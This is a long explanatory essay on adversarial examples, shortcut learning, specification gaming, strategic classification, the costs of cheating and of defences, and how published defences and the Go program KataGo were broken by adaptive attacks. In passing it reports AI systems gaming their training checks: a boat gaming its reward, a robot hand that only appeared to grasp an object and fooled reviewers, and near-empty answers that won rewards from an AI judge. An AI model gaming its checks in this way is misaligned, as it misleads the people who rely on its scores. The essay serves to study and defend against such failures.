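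To sort individual cases, Crawford and colleagues show the altered picture to four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If these networks' outputs change about as much as they do between ordinary pictures of the two classes, the alteration has probably used a feature that all the networks share. If the outputs barely change, it has probably used a quirk of the first network.

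The answer depended on the size of the change. When each pixel could change by up to three brightness steps out of 255, 39.6 per cent of the successful pictures moved the other networks less than a tenth of the distance between classes. With changes of up to eight steps, only 0.2 per cent did. An owner who tests only with the larger changes would therefore see almost no quirks.

A rougher test is to flip, crop or slightly rotate the picture, if the network was trained on such changes. After these changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1 per cent of the time, while 85.7 per cent of those made to fool a single network went back to the right one. Crawford and colleagues ran these tests only on small pictures. They think quirks and features probably lie on a spectrum.

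Their results also complicate a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by a robust network. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt pictures became more robust, which suggested that the fault lay in the data. In the 2026 repetition, a network trained this way classified 42.2 per cent of pictures correctly under changes of up to three steps, compared with 3.7 per cent for a standard network. At eight steps its accuracy was only 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for a network trained directly on altered pictures. Crawford and colleagues found that the network had gone back to using fragile features, apparently because robust features are themselves built from fragile ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already argued that many patterns that look meaningless on their own are entangled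 with meaningful ones.

Another explanation is what researchers call superposition. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Evidence for one class then affects the scores of others. If seven classes shared two dimensions at equal angles, each unit of evidence for one class would add about 0.62 to the score of each neighbouring class.

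Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks. Every input number was genuine evidence for one class, so they could recompute the right answer after any change. A gradient search found changes in almost exactly the direction predicted from the overlaps, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. As the overlaps in different networks became more alike, the share of adversarial examples that transferred between them rose from 5 to 98 per cent.

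Ilyas and colleagues took transfer as a sign that networks share fragile features of the data. In these artificial networks, adversarial examples transferred without any such feature, so transfer alone can't prove that one exists. This result also weakens the test with four extra networks, since they might all share the same overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues argue that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary, and their evidence from image classifiers is less direct. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) also concluded, from experiments on toy models and an image classifier, that superposition is at least one cause.

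### Useful patterns that nobody attacked

A pattern that is useful on average can cause mistakes even when nobody is looking for them. Robert Geirhos and colleagues named the general problem "shortcut learning" in 2020. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the usual tests but fails under other conditions. Engstrom and colleagues describe a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels other green pictures as frogs.

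Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, searched 50,000 unaltered photographs for such mistakes. A standard network mislabelled 2,140 photographs, or 4.3 per cent, that a robust network labelled correctly. With fine detail removed from those 2,140, the standard network labelled 31.8 per cent of them correctly, which suggests that the detail had caused those errors.

That figure needs some caution because Zhang and colleagues chose these pictures for being ones the standard network got wrong, so its accuracy on them started at zero and any change could only improve it. They also found that trimming the edges by 2 per cent removed about a third of the pictures from the group, but others replaced them and the total hardly changed. They take this as a sign that the weakness is a property of the model and the data together, though the same thing would happen if many of the pictures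 were borderline cases.

It is also unclear whether a pattern that people can't see should count as a fault. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in 2020 that some of these patterns may be artefacts of the way networks process images, comparable to lens flare in a photograph. Someone who understands cameras can use a flare to work out where the sun was, even though the flare is not part of the scene. On this view, the owner should find out how a pattern arises before deciding whether to remove it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard. If the fragile features are as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

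If the owner wants the classifier to label pictures as people do, relying on a fragile pattern is a fault even if the pattern is informative. The fault then also lies in the training objective, which rewarded accuracy on ordinary pictures, because the pattern helped the model achieve that accuracy.

### Are adversarial examples and specification gaming one problem?

The table compares both with the slug.

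| | Slug | Adversarial example | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what searches | A customer | An attacker or tester, usually with a program | Usually the training algorithm |
| What the search covers | Objects that fit the slot | Changes to an input, or whole new inputs | Ways of behaving |
| What gives the wrong result | A sensor and its acceptance window | A trained model | A reward function, reward model or set of tests |
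| Who gains | The customer | The attacker, or nobody if it is a test | Nobody need gain, though the score rises |

The case for treating them as one problem rests on the training objective. Rudner and Toner point out that developers train image classifiers to make the fewest mistakes on a given set of labelled pictures, as a proxy for labelling any picture correctly. A network that relies on invisible textures has met that objective, just as the boat met the objective in its game. On this account, the classifier in the experiment with mislabelled pictures was gaming its specification, and an adversarial example reveals such gaming. A taxonomy of Goodhart's law by Manheim and Garrabrant (2019), which Thomas and Uminsky summarise, also puts both under one heading. It covers proxies that fail because they differ from the goal, because someone pushes them to extremes, because they don't cause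 the goal, or because an adversary games them.

Nakkiran's black and white squares are hard for this account to explain, because the network was easy to fool even though the label definition was sound and the data contained no fragile pattern. If the objective counts as badly specified because it also rewarded matching the wrong labels, then almost any training error is a bad specification, and the term no longer helps anyone find a fault.

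Adversarial examples and specification gaming also differ in practice. An attacker who finds an adversarial example normally leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas training changes the agent so that it repeats the trick. An owner can limit how often outsiders query a classifier, but a training algorithm has to receive the score. An adversarial example can also cause a false rejection, as when an altered picture of a genuine customer fails a face check, while specification gaming always involves a score that is too high. Ortega and Maini treat specification and robustness as separate categories of AI safety, and Thomas and Uminsky distinguish reward hacking, which they see as an algorithm's internal behaviour, from gaming that involves people.

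However, the two names don't correspond to the two kinds of fault. Training algorithms exploited a bad rule in the case of the boat and a bad implementation of a reasonable rule in the case of the simulated aircraft. Attackers exposed a faulty model with the altered cat and a faulty rule with some altered digits, which people now saw as different digits even though the classifier was proven to keep its original label.

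The terms "adversarial example" and "specification gaming" therefore describe how someone found a weakness more than where it lies. A tester looking for false acceptances can treat them as one problem, since in both cases a search finds inputs or behaviour that the check wrongly accepts, but an engineer choosing what to repair needs more than either term. The near-empty answers that earned rewards from an AI judge fit both terms, because they fooled a trained model and were found through training. To locate the fault, the engineer would still need to ask whether a faultless comparison with the reference answer would have accepted them. Such a comparison would have rejected them, so the fault was in the judge.

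## Choosing a remedy by its cost to cheats and to honest users

After finding the fault, an owner usually has several possible repairs, and none will stop every cheat. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes the usual aim in computer security as raising the attacker's costs as much as possible at the least cost to the defender. To compare repairs this way, the owner has to estimate what cheating is worth. The owner should also count the burden each repair puts on honest users, who may far outnumber the cheats.

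### The cheat's sum

An attempt is worth making if

*pV* > *c* + *qF*,

where *p* is the chance that the input passes, *V* is the value of the prize, *c* is the cost of the attempt, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the penalty.

Suppose the slug in the earlier coin example, which passes 2.3 per cent of the time, costs 2 cents to make and buys a drink worth 25 cents. The machine returns the slugs it refuses, so the cheat loses the 2 cents only on a success. Each attempt earns, on average, 2.3 per cent of 23 cents, or about half a cent. At one attempt every five seconds, the cheat makes about $3.80 an hour. If the machine's cheat flag cuts the chance of passing to 0.135 per cent, hourly earnings fall to 22 cents.

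Even a small risk of punishment can outweigh such a small gain. A cheat who gets caught once in every 10,000 attempts and pays a $500 fine each time loses an average of 5 cents an attempt, about ten times the expected gain.

Most of an online cheat's effort goes into finding an input that passes, which the cheat can then copy for free. Suppose finding a wording that gets past a spam filter costs $1,000, and each advertisement delivered earns a tenth of a cent. The cheat breaks even at one million copies and takes in $10,000 from ten million. If the owner changes the filter after 500,000 copies, the cheat loses $500. So an owner who can't prevent the first success may still make cheating unprofitable by limiting how often it can be repeated.

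Once one person finds a trick, others may use it too. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to swap advice on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | Effect on the cheat | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Measure another property | Fewer fakes pass, or a good fake costs more | More genuine inputs fail |
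| Require a signature or a single-use registered number | A copy no longer passes | The owner must issue and track every item, and some honest people won't have one |
| Keep the rule secret | The search takes longer | Honest users can't tell why they failed |
| Vary the test | A trick stops working sooner | The owner must keep updating the test |
| Have a person review cases | Crude fakes fail | Wages and delays |
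| Punish cheats afterwards | Each attempt carries a risk | Investigations and false accusations |
| Lower the prize | Each success earns less | Honest users may get less too |

Measuring another property works best if faking it would defeat the cheat's purpose. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a spam message with a link to malware. The spammer could remove the link to look innocent, but the message would then be useless. Checking for harmless words is a much weaker test because the spammer can add them without making the message less useful.

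A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. It would show that a bottle-deposit receipt was genuine and unaltered. But a copy would carry the same signature, so the till would still need a register of single-use numbers.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) recommends signing each training picture together with its label, so that changing either one later would break the signature. An attacker could still tamper with pictures before anyone labelled them, or get a job as a labeller, but both are harder.

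Raff and colleagues also describe criminals who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. They suggest that businesses should have registered in person and received a cryptographic key. That would have made a stolen photograph useless, though thieves can steal keys too, and every honest business would have had to make the trip.

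Secrecy makes it harder to search for ways around a check. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attacks succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time with imperfect knowledge of a model, and 100 per cent of the time with full knowledge. But Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, though they allow that some classifiers may not work well without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. An owner can reasonably use secrecy to delay cheats, but should assume that it will eventually fail.

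A trick remains useful for less time if the test varies. A voice check can require a new random phrase each time, so a recording of an earlier phrase fails. Raff and colleagues suggest that even retraining a model every quarter can stop an attack from working. However, networks trained for the same task often share weaknesses, so the old trick may still work on a retrained model.

Human review stops fakes that would fool only a machine. Reviewing a random sample also shows how common cheating is. An owner who finds no cheats in 300 randomly chosen cases can be 95 per cent confident that they make up less than 1 per cent of all cases, provided the reviewers would recognise a cheat. This would not reassure the tax office, which could lose millions to a few frauds. Reviewers also make mistakes, as they did with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

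Lowering the prize discourages cheats without the owner having to identify them. It burdens honest users least when the owner can delay part of the prize instead of cancelling it. A lender, for example, could start new borrowers on small loans and offer larger ones after they repay.

### Penalties and false accusations

A lender who can't verify a claim may have to ignore it, even if it helps identify reliable borrowers. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) analyse what changes when a firm can audit claims and punish false ones.

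In their example, an applicant just misses the required score. The applicant could earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, overstate income at a cost of 0.3, or overstate assets at a cost of 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and getting caught costs 1, so a cheat who gets caught ends up 2 worse off than one who succeeds.

If the firm detects 5 per cent of false claims, the risk of being caught adds 0.1 to the cost of each lie. Inflating the assets then costs 0.3 in total and is still the cheapest option. If the firm detects 40 per cent, the risk adds 0.8. The two lies then cost 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

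In this example, the firm needs to detect only 20 per cent of false claims about assets and 15 per cent of those about income. At those rates, neither lie is cheaper than the credential. If the firm audited more, it would deter no more applicants like this one, but it would wrongly accuse honest people more often. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that overall welfare is therefore highest when the firm audits just enough to deter gaming.

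A cheat cares only about the chance of detection multiplied by the loss, so a 20 per cent chance of losing 2 has the same effect as a 4 per cent chance of losing 10. The heavier penalty is much worse for an honest person whom the firm wrongly accuses. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear this harm prefers severe penalties and little detection, while someone planning for everyone's welfare would prefer lighter penalties and more detection.

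These mathematical results assume that applicants know how likely the firm is to detect a lie. Penalties also require the owner to identify and reach the culprit, which is often possible with a loan applicant but rarely with a stranger at a vending machine or a spammer abroad.

### When people adjust to a cut-off

Honest people respond to rules too. Hardt and colleagues point out that the number of books in a home is a good predictor of a child's success at school. If schools used this number for admissions, parents could cheaply and legally fill an attic with unread books.

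Hardt and colleagues call this problem strategic classification and model it as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule, and then a player called Contestant may alter the features the rule measures, at a cost. Contestant does so only if the change is enough to pass and costs less than passing is worth. Jury tries to choose a rule that gives the right answers after Contestant responds.

Suppose that people with an honest score of at least 50 are qualified. Passing is worth $20 and each extra point costs $2, so it is worth buying up to 10 points. With a cut-off of 50, people with honest scores between 40 and 50 buy enough points to pass. If the designer raises the cut-off to 60, passing is worth the cost only for people with an honest score of at least 50.

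The table assumes that there are 100 people for each point on the scale, spread evenly, and that everyone pays when it is worthwhile.

| Cut-off | Unqualified people who pass | Total paid by qualified people | Qualified people who must pay to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | $0 | 0 |
| 55 | 500 | $2,500 | 500 |
| 60 | 0 | $10,000 | 1,000 |

With the cut-off at 60, the designer accepts exactly the right people, but 1,000 of them have paid an average of $10 each to prove they qualify. Any who can't or won't pay fail. If only half of the people near the cut-off were willing to pay, a cut-off of 60 would reject 500 qualified people, while a cut-off of 50 would accept 500 unqualified ones. Raising the cut-off therefore reduces mistakes only if more than half would pay.

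Finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general, but Hardt and colleagues showed that a designer can do it efficiently for some kinds of cost, including a fixed cost per point. They also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of what it would cost spammers to change their messages. The method outperformed a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost model was inaccurate. They measured success by accuracy, which doesn't count the cost to honest people.

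Milli and colleagues call that expense the social burden, the average cost to a qualified person of meeting the rule. They proved that, under broad assumptions about costs, any rule that gives the institution better results than a rule that ignores gaming also increases this burden. They recommend considering cut-offs between the two extremes. In the example, a cut-off of 55 keeps out half as many unqualified people as a cut-off of 60, at a quarter of the cost to qualified people.

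The burden can also fall unevenly. If a point costs some people $4 instead of $2, buying more than five is not worth it for them. With a cut-off of 60, qualified people in this group who score between 50 and 55 give up, and those who score between 55 and 60 pay twice as much as others with the same score.

A group can be worse off even when raising a score is equally hard for everyone, if its qualified members start with lower scores. In 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a higher cut-off would widen the gap in burden between the two groups. The difference in scores comes from real data, but Milli and colleagues had to assume how hard it is to raise a score.

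### Effort that improves the person

Hardt and colleagues judge a rule by how well it classifies people as they were before they responded to it, so in their model every change counts as gaming. But if the $2 in the example pays for useful study, someone who rises from 45 to 50 has become qualified. Raising the cut-off to 60 would then reject people the designer should want to accept.

Kleinberg and Raghavan ask how a rule can reward real improvement more than gaming. In their example, a teacher marks a test and homework. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to only one. Cheating is therefore the quickest way to raise either mark on its own.

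The teacher can still make studying the best choice by counting both marks. If they count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the overall mark, while an hour of cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80 per cent, studying still adds 2 but cheating on the test adds 2.4. With these numbers, neither mark should count for more than two-thirds of the overall mark. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that suitable weights also exist when each extra hour of work adds less than the one before.

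No weighting can help if studying raises marks too slowly. If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, a student could gain the same points from 20 minutes of cheating on the test and 20 minutes of copying homework. No rule that rewards higher marks would then make studying worthwhile, so the teacher would have to make cheating harder or use a different test.

The same approach could work for a website that ranks restaurants by reviews and by number of visitors. The second measure helps because better food would improve both, while a restaurant that cheats would have to pay for fake reviews and fake visits separately.

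Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people know how their effort affects the result and choose the best option. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) drops part of that assumption by considering people who may not fully understand the rule or know which features really matter. They might work hard at the wrong thing without meaning to game the check, which is another argument against keeping the rule secret.

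Improving some features doesn't make people better qualified. Buying books that go unread doesn't make a child a better student, and overstating assets doesn't make a borrower richer. Owners should verify such features or give them little weight. If improving a feature does make people better qualified, the owner can publish it and encourage them to improve it.

### What real attackers do

A remedy saves money only if it blocks a method that someone would otherwise use. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that much work on adversarial examples fails this test. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same set-up, in which an attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. Many of these papers cited security as the reason for the work, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find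 a convincing real case in which an attacker needed a change that nobody could see.

Gilmer and colleagues argued that knocking over a stop sign takes less skill than subtly altering it to confuse a self-driving car, and works every time. Researchers had often cited the subtle alteration as a danger. Gilmer and colleagues also considered a forged cheque designed to make a machine read a larger amount. A bank teller who compared the image with the transaction would reverse the payment, so an ordinary forgery might work better. People who stream boxing matches illegally do alter the video to evade detection, but they can crop it obviously because their viewers don't mind.

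A defence against small changes may do little against larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for handwritten digits that had survived many attacks under the usual limit on the size of changes. It failed on every digit when they changed only the background. Drawing a line across the digit also made it fail, after a median of six tries. People could still read the digits in both tests.

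Many defences also cause a classifier to make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. An attacker who can submit many pictures may then succeed without altering any, by submitting them until the classifier makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that owners should assume that a rise in ordinary errors makes a system less secure.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this in the paper itself. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Errors caused by small changes found with gradients meet all three conditions. He also defended research on such changes as basic science that might help security later.

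Goodfellow wanted designers to estimate how often attackers would be present, rather than assume they would always or never be there. In one comparison, a hardened model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time.

Raff and colleagues give a formula for choosing between a robust model and an ordinary one. If a successful attack and an ordinary mistake do equal harm, the robust model is worth using as long as the accuracy it loses is no more than the share of inputs that are attacks multiplied by the ordinary model's accuracy. With 1 per cent attacks and an ordinary accuracy of 95 per cent, the robust model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the minimum falls to about 86.3 per cent. The formula leaves out the cost of training, which can be 100 to over 1,000 times higher for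 a robust model.

Later evidence mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues' account of what attackers do. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) cites the same group for a similar finding about systems that detect network intrusions. It argues that simple changes made without knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers, so resource-intensive defences against gradient-based attacks would bring little benefit in these systems. But the 2026 paper repeats an earlier finding, and unnoticed attacks would not be reported.

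The lack of gradients may also offer limited protection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could search with random changes instead. A defence that only made gradients harder to calculate would not stop such a search.

Raff and colleagues examined eight supposedly real-world cases. The tax fraud was the clearest example of criminals profiting. Several others were academic demonstrations, and security researchers had found some of the rest and reported them to the companies. In one of these, researchers got malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance with a method much like that of spammers who add harmless words to a message. They could study the product closely because the company sold it to home users. Raff and colleagues thought a robust model was one of the few workable remedies in that case.

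They recommend robust models mainly for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They advise most other businesses to start with cheaper protection outside the model, such as access controls and random audits. They expect this advice to change as owners block the easier attacks and the model eventually becomes the easiest target left.

### Gaming that corrects a mistake

Some people alter an input because the check would otherwise give the wrong answer. Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, calls this a workaround and describes it as the opposite of an adversarial example.

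Slee cites research by Jennifer Raso on welfare offices in Ontario, where an automated system took over decisions about benefits. Caseworkers learned to enter clients' details so that the system's decisions came closer to their own reading of the clients' needs and the law. American doctors have similar reasons to work around insurers' rules when they think a patient needs treatment.

In a laboratory, researchers know the right answer, so they can easily tell a workaround from an attack. Slee argues that this is often impossible outside one. If experts disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, nobody can be sure whether a doctor who altered the record was misleading the system or correcting it.

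Slee was responding to an article in *Science* that warned of doctors and hospitals manipulating medical AI for money. The article proposed storing a digital fingerprint of each medical image to reveal later tampering. Slee objected that this would block workarounds as well as fraud, and that it treated doctors as the likely attackers while largely ignoring insurers, who have their own financial reasons to refuse claims.

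The objection doesn't justify every alteration. If an insurer's policy covers a treatment but its software rejects the claim, the rejection is wrong by the insurer's own standard, and a workaround corrects it. A doctor who uses a workaround to get an uncovered treatment paid for is gaming the check, even if the patient needs the treatment. Workarounds also favour patients whose doctors know the tricks. A quick appeal to a person would help more patients and show the insurer where its rule fails.

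An owner should therefore find out who is altering their inputs, and why, before trying to stop them. In the example with the cut-off at 60, everyone who buys points to pass has an honest score of at least 50, so rejecting them all would turn away only qualified people.

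## Testing whether a remedy holds

A repair usually stops the trick that prompted it, because its designer had that trick in mind. The check's owner also needs to know whether the repair stops a new trick devised by someone who has studied it.

One detector for adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to fool a classifier, added random noise to each picture and rejected it if the classifier's scores shifted too far. Its designers had noticed that noise shifted the scores much more for altered pictures than for ordinary ones, and they reported that the detector caught 71.4 per cent of altered pictures. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then searched for altered pictures whose scores responded to noise like those of ordinary ones. Every picture they made fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of them, because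 it relied on a trait of the pictures that existing search programs produced.

### Setting the terms

A test result means little unless the tester states what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what counts as a success. Security researchers call this the threat model. For a coin validator, the tester might be allowed to buy an identical validator, take it apart and insert any object into the slot, but not to open the machine under test.

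Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ask designers to make claims that others can check, such as 90 per cent accuracy against an attacker with full access who may change each pixel by a stated amount. They accept that a designer may keep some things secret, but think the attacker should at least know the network's design and training method and be able to submit inputs. They also reject artificial limits on computing time, and do not count a classifier as more robust because fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one.

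The attack should come after the designer has finished the defence, so that the attacker can aim at its weakest part. If the designer then changes the defence, the attacker has to start again.

When several attacks are available, the tester should count an input as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 30 of 100 pictures. Its accuracy is 70 per cent against either attack alone, but if the two sets of pictures don't overlap, an attacker who can use both will reduce it to 40 per cent.

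### Twenty-two defences tested again

Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences for image classifiers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted in 2018. The designers claimed that their defences withstood an attacker with full access, but they had not proved it mathematically. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, which give a standard search program no useful direction to follow when looking for pictures that fool the network. Such pictures still existed, and better searches found them. Six of the seven defences failed completely and the seventh failed in part.

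One of the six was thermometer encoding. A network normally receives a pixel's brightness as a single number. Thermometer encoding replaces that number with a row of ones and zeros, like mercury rising past the marks on a scale. With ten marks, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The designers hoped to break up the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. But a tiny change in brightness usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the standard search has nothing to follow.

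The designers wrote a search for changes to the encoded pictures that would fool the network, and used it both to train the network and to test it. In their test, which allowed changes of up to eight brightness steps per pixel, the network still labelled 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding to work out which way to change each pixel, and accuracy fell to 30 per cent. A network trained on altered pictures without the encoding still got about 47 per cent right. Adding the encoding had made pictures easier to alter successfully, because the network had learned to resist only the designers' weak search.

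In the designers' own tests, pictures made to fool a different network cut accuracy to 67 per cent, while the search with full access cut it only to 80. An attacker with full access can do anything an outsider can, so that search must have been poor. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a poor search, such as random changes that succeed where the search fails.

Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that the list doesn't cover every case. A defence may need a better test even if it shows none of the signs that would make one necessary.

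By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test by their designers, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 such defences from leading conferences and found that all were weaker than claimed. Some designers had reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence, and others had used attacks that searched for the wrong thing.

Tramèr and colleagues had expected one defence to survive because its designers seemed to have done everything right. It paired a classifier with a separate detector for each class, so an altered picture could get past it only by receiving a wrong label and then satisfying the detector for that label. The designers tested the defence with a search that tried to raise the scores of all the detectors for wrong classes. This was a bad proxy for success because it used much of the permitted change on detectors that did not matter. When Tramèr and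 colleagues aimed at one wrong class at a time, accuracy under attack fell from 30 to 11 per cent.

The table gives accuracy under attack for four of the re-tested defences.

| Defence | Designers' test | Re-test | Weakness of the designers' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with training on altered pictures | 80% | 30% | The search could not follow the code's jumps |
| Random resizing and padding of the picture | 32.8% | 0% | The search covered only a few of the random patterns |
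| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with training on altered pictures | 50% | 0.16% | The search relied on gradients that the defence had scrambled |
| A classifier with a detector for each class | 30% | 11% | The search aimed at the wrong score |

The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed searching more of the random patterns as computationally impossible. Randomness also weakened another of the 13 defences, which gave the wrong label 5 to 10 per cent of the time when it received the same unaltered picture repeatedly. An attacker could resubmit a picture until the classifier made a mistake.

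These counts don't show what share of all published defences would fail. Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, though they reported on all of them. In all but one case, the designers replied and accepted that the new attack worked.

No single attack would have beaten all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing. Later evidence on agents that act over many steps supports tailoring each attack to the defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports testing six defences against 432 versions of one attack program, each with different settings. The strongest 5 per cent of versions, about 22, differed greatly from one defence to another. A tester who tuned the program against one defence and reused it on the next would probably have used a weak version.

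### Training on the attack

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the claims for the other two defences of 2018. Both used adversarial training, which means searching for adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. The best-known version solves a min-max problem:

minimise over *θ*: *E*[max over *δ* of *J*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)].

As before, *θ* stands for the network's parameters and *J* for the loss on a picture *x* with the correct label *y*. The change *δ* may not alter any pixel by more than *ε*, and *E* is the average over the training pictures. For each batch of pictures, the training program uses a gradient search to look for the permitted changes that raise the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures.

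Suppose one network has an average loss of 0.1 on ordinary pictures and 5 on the worst altered ones, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.8. Ordinary training favors the first network and adversarial training favors the second. The second network may do worse on ordinary pictures because it doesn't use faint textures, which help classify them but which an attacker can easily reverse.

On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifiers label nearly all unaltered pictures correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarially trained network that labels 93.68 per cent of them correctly, and 73.71 per cent after an attack. If every mistake does equal harm, this network makes fewer mistakes overall than an ordinary network that is right on 95 per cent of unaltered pictures and no attacked ones,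 once attacks exceed 1.8 per cent of inputs. If the ordinary network is right on 99.5 per cent of unaltered pictures, the threshold is 7.3 per cent.

The search also slows training. With the usual ten search steps for each picture, a round of training takes about nine times as long as an ordinary round. The protection is also specific to the changes used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that a network trained against small changes to every pixel gains only limited protection when the size of a change is measured in another way.

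### The best scores and the people who took the same test

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, exists because more than 2,000 papers had left it unclear which defences worked. It tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, only some of which use gradients. Using the same attacks on every classifier makes the scores comparable. But an adaptive attack, designed for a particular classifier, might fool it more often, so each score is an upper bound on the classifier's robustness. The organisers therefore also welcome results from adaptive attacks.

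In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached a record 73.71 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with changes of up to eight brightness steps, up from 71.07 per cent. Their network had trained on 300 million synthetic pictures.

To find out how much further size could take such networks, Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of them and fitted the formula

loss = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*,

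where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the results. (*E* is a constant here, not an average.) The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but *E* remains. Even with unlimited synthetic pictures as good as real ones, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent. Approaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. This extrapolates a very long way, since training the record network took a little over 10²¹, and a better training method would change the formula.

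Three members of the team then tried to label the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the record network, and got about 64 per cent right on average. Assuming they would have labelled every other altered picture correctly, their overall score would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted limit. Three people are a small sample, though, and pictures designed to fool people rather than the network might have lowered their scores further.

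Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because too few of their testers, who included the AI model GPT-4, could still recognise the labelled object. For 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the human testers chose the same wrong class. The benchmark's written criterion, that a picture keeps its label after any change of up to eight steps, was therefore wrong for about 7 per cent of the 10,000 test pictures.

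Without the invalid pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49 per cent and the estimated human score to 96.46 per cent. The human score was bound to rise, because the same people's answers helped decide which pictures to remove. The network still trails by 17 percentage points, slightly more than before, so the invalid pictures don't explain the gap.

### Superhuman Go programs and a weak opponent

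A Go program has a better chance of being robust than an image classifier does. The best Go programs play far better than any person, an opponent has few legal moves to choose from, and guarding against tricks is part of playing well.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at superhuman settings. The same opponent lost to human amateurs. It beat KataGo by leading it into a blunder over a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo failed to detect that the group was in danger. The trick also worked on other Go programs, and human experts could learn to use it.

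*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. KataGo's developers had already begun training it on games that started from ring positions. Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of adversarial training, in which an opponent and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. They then trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the old type.

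The original opponent never won a game against the first defence. After further training against the repaired program, it won 92 per cent of its games, and this training took only 8 per cent as much computing as the defence. The table shows how other new opponents did. A Go program searches ahead before each move, and it plays better with more search steps.

| Defence | New opponent's method | Program's search steps per move | Games the new opponent won |
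|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | A new trick that did not use rings | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions | A new version of the ring trick | 4,096 | 65% |
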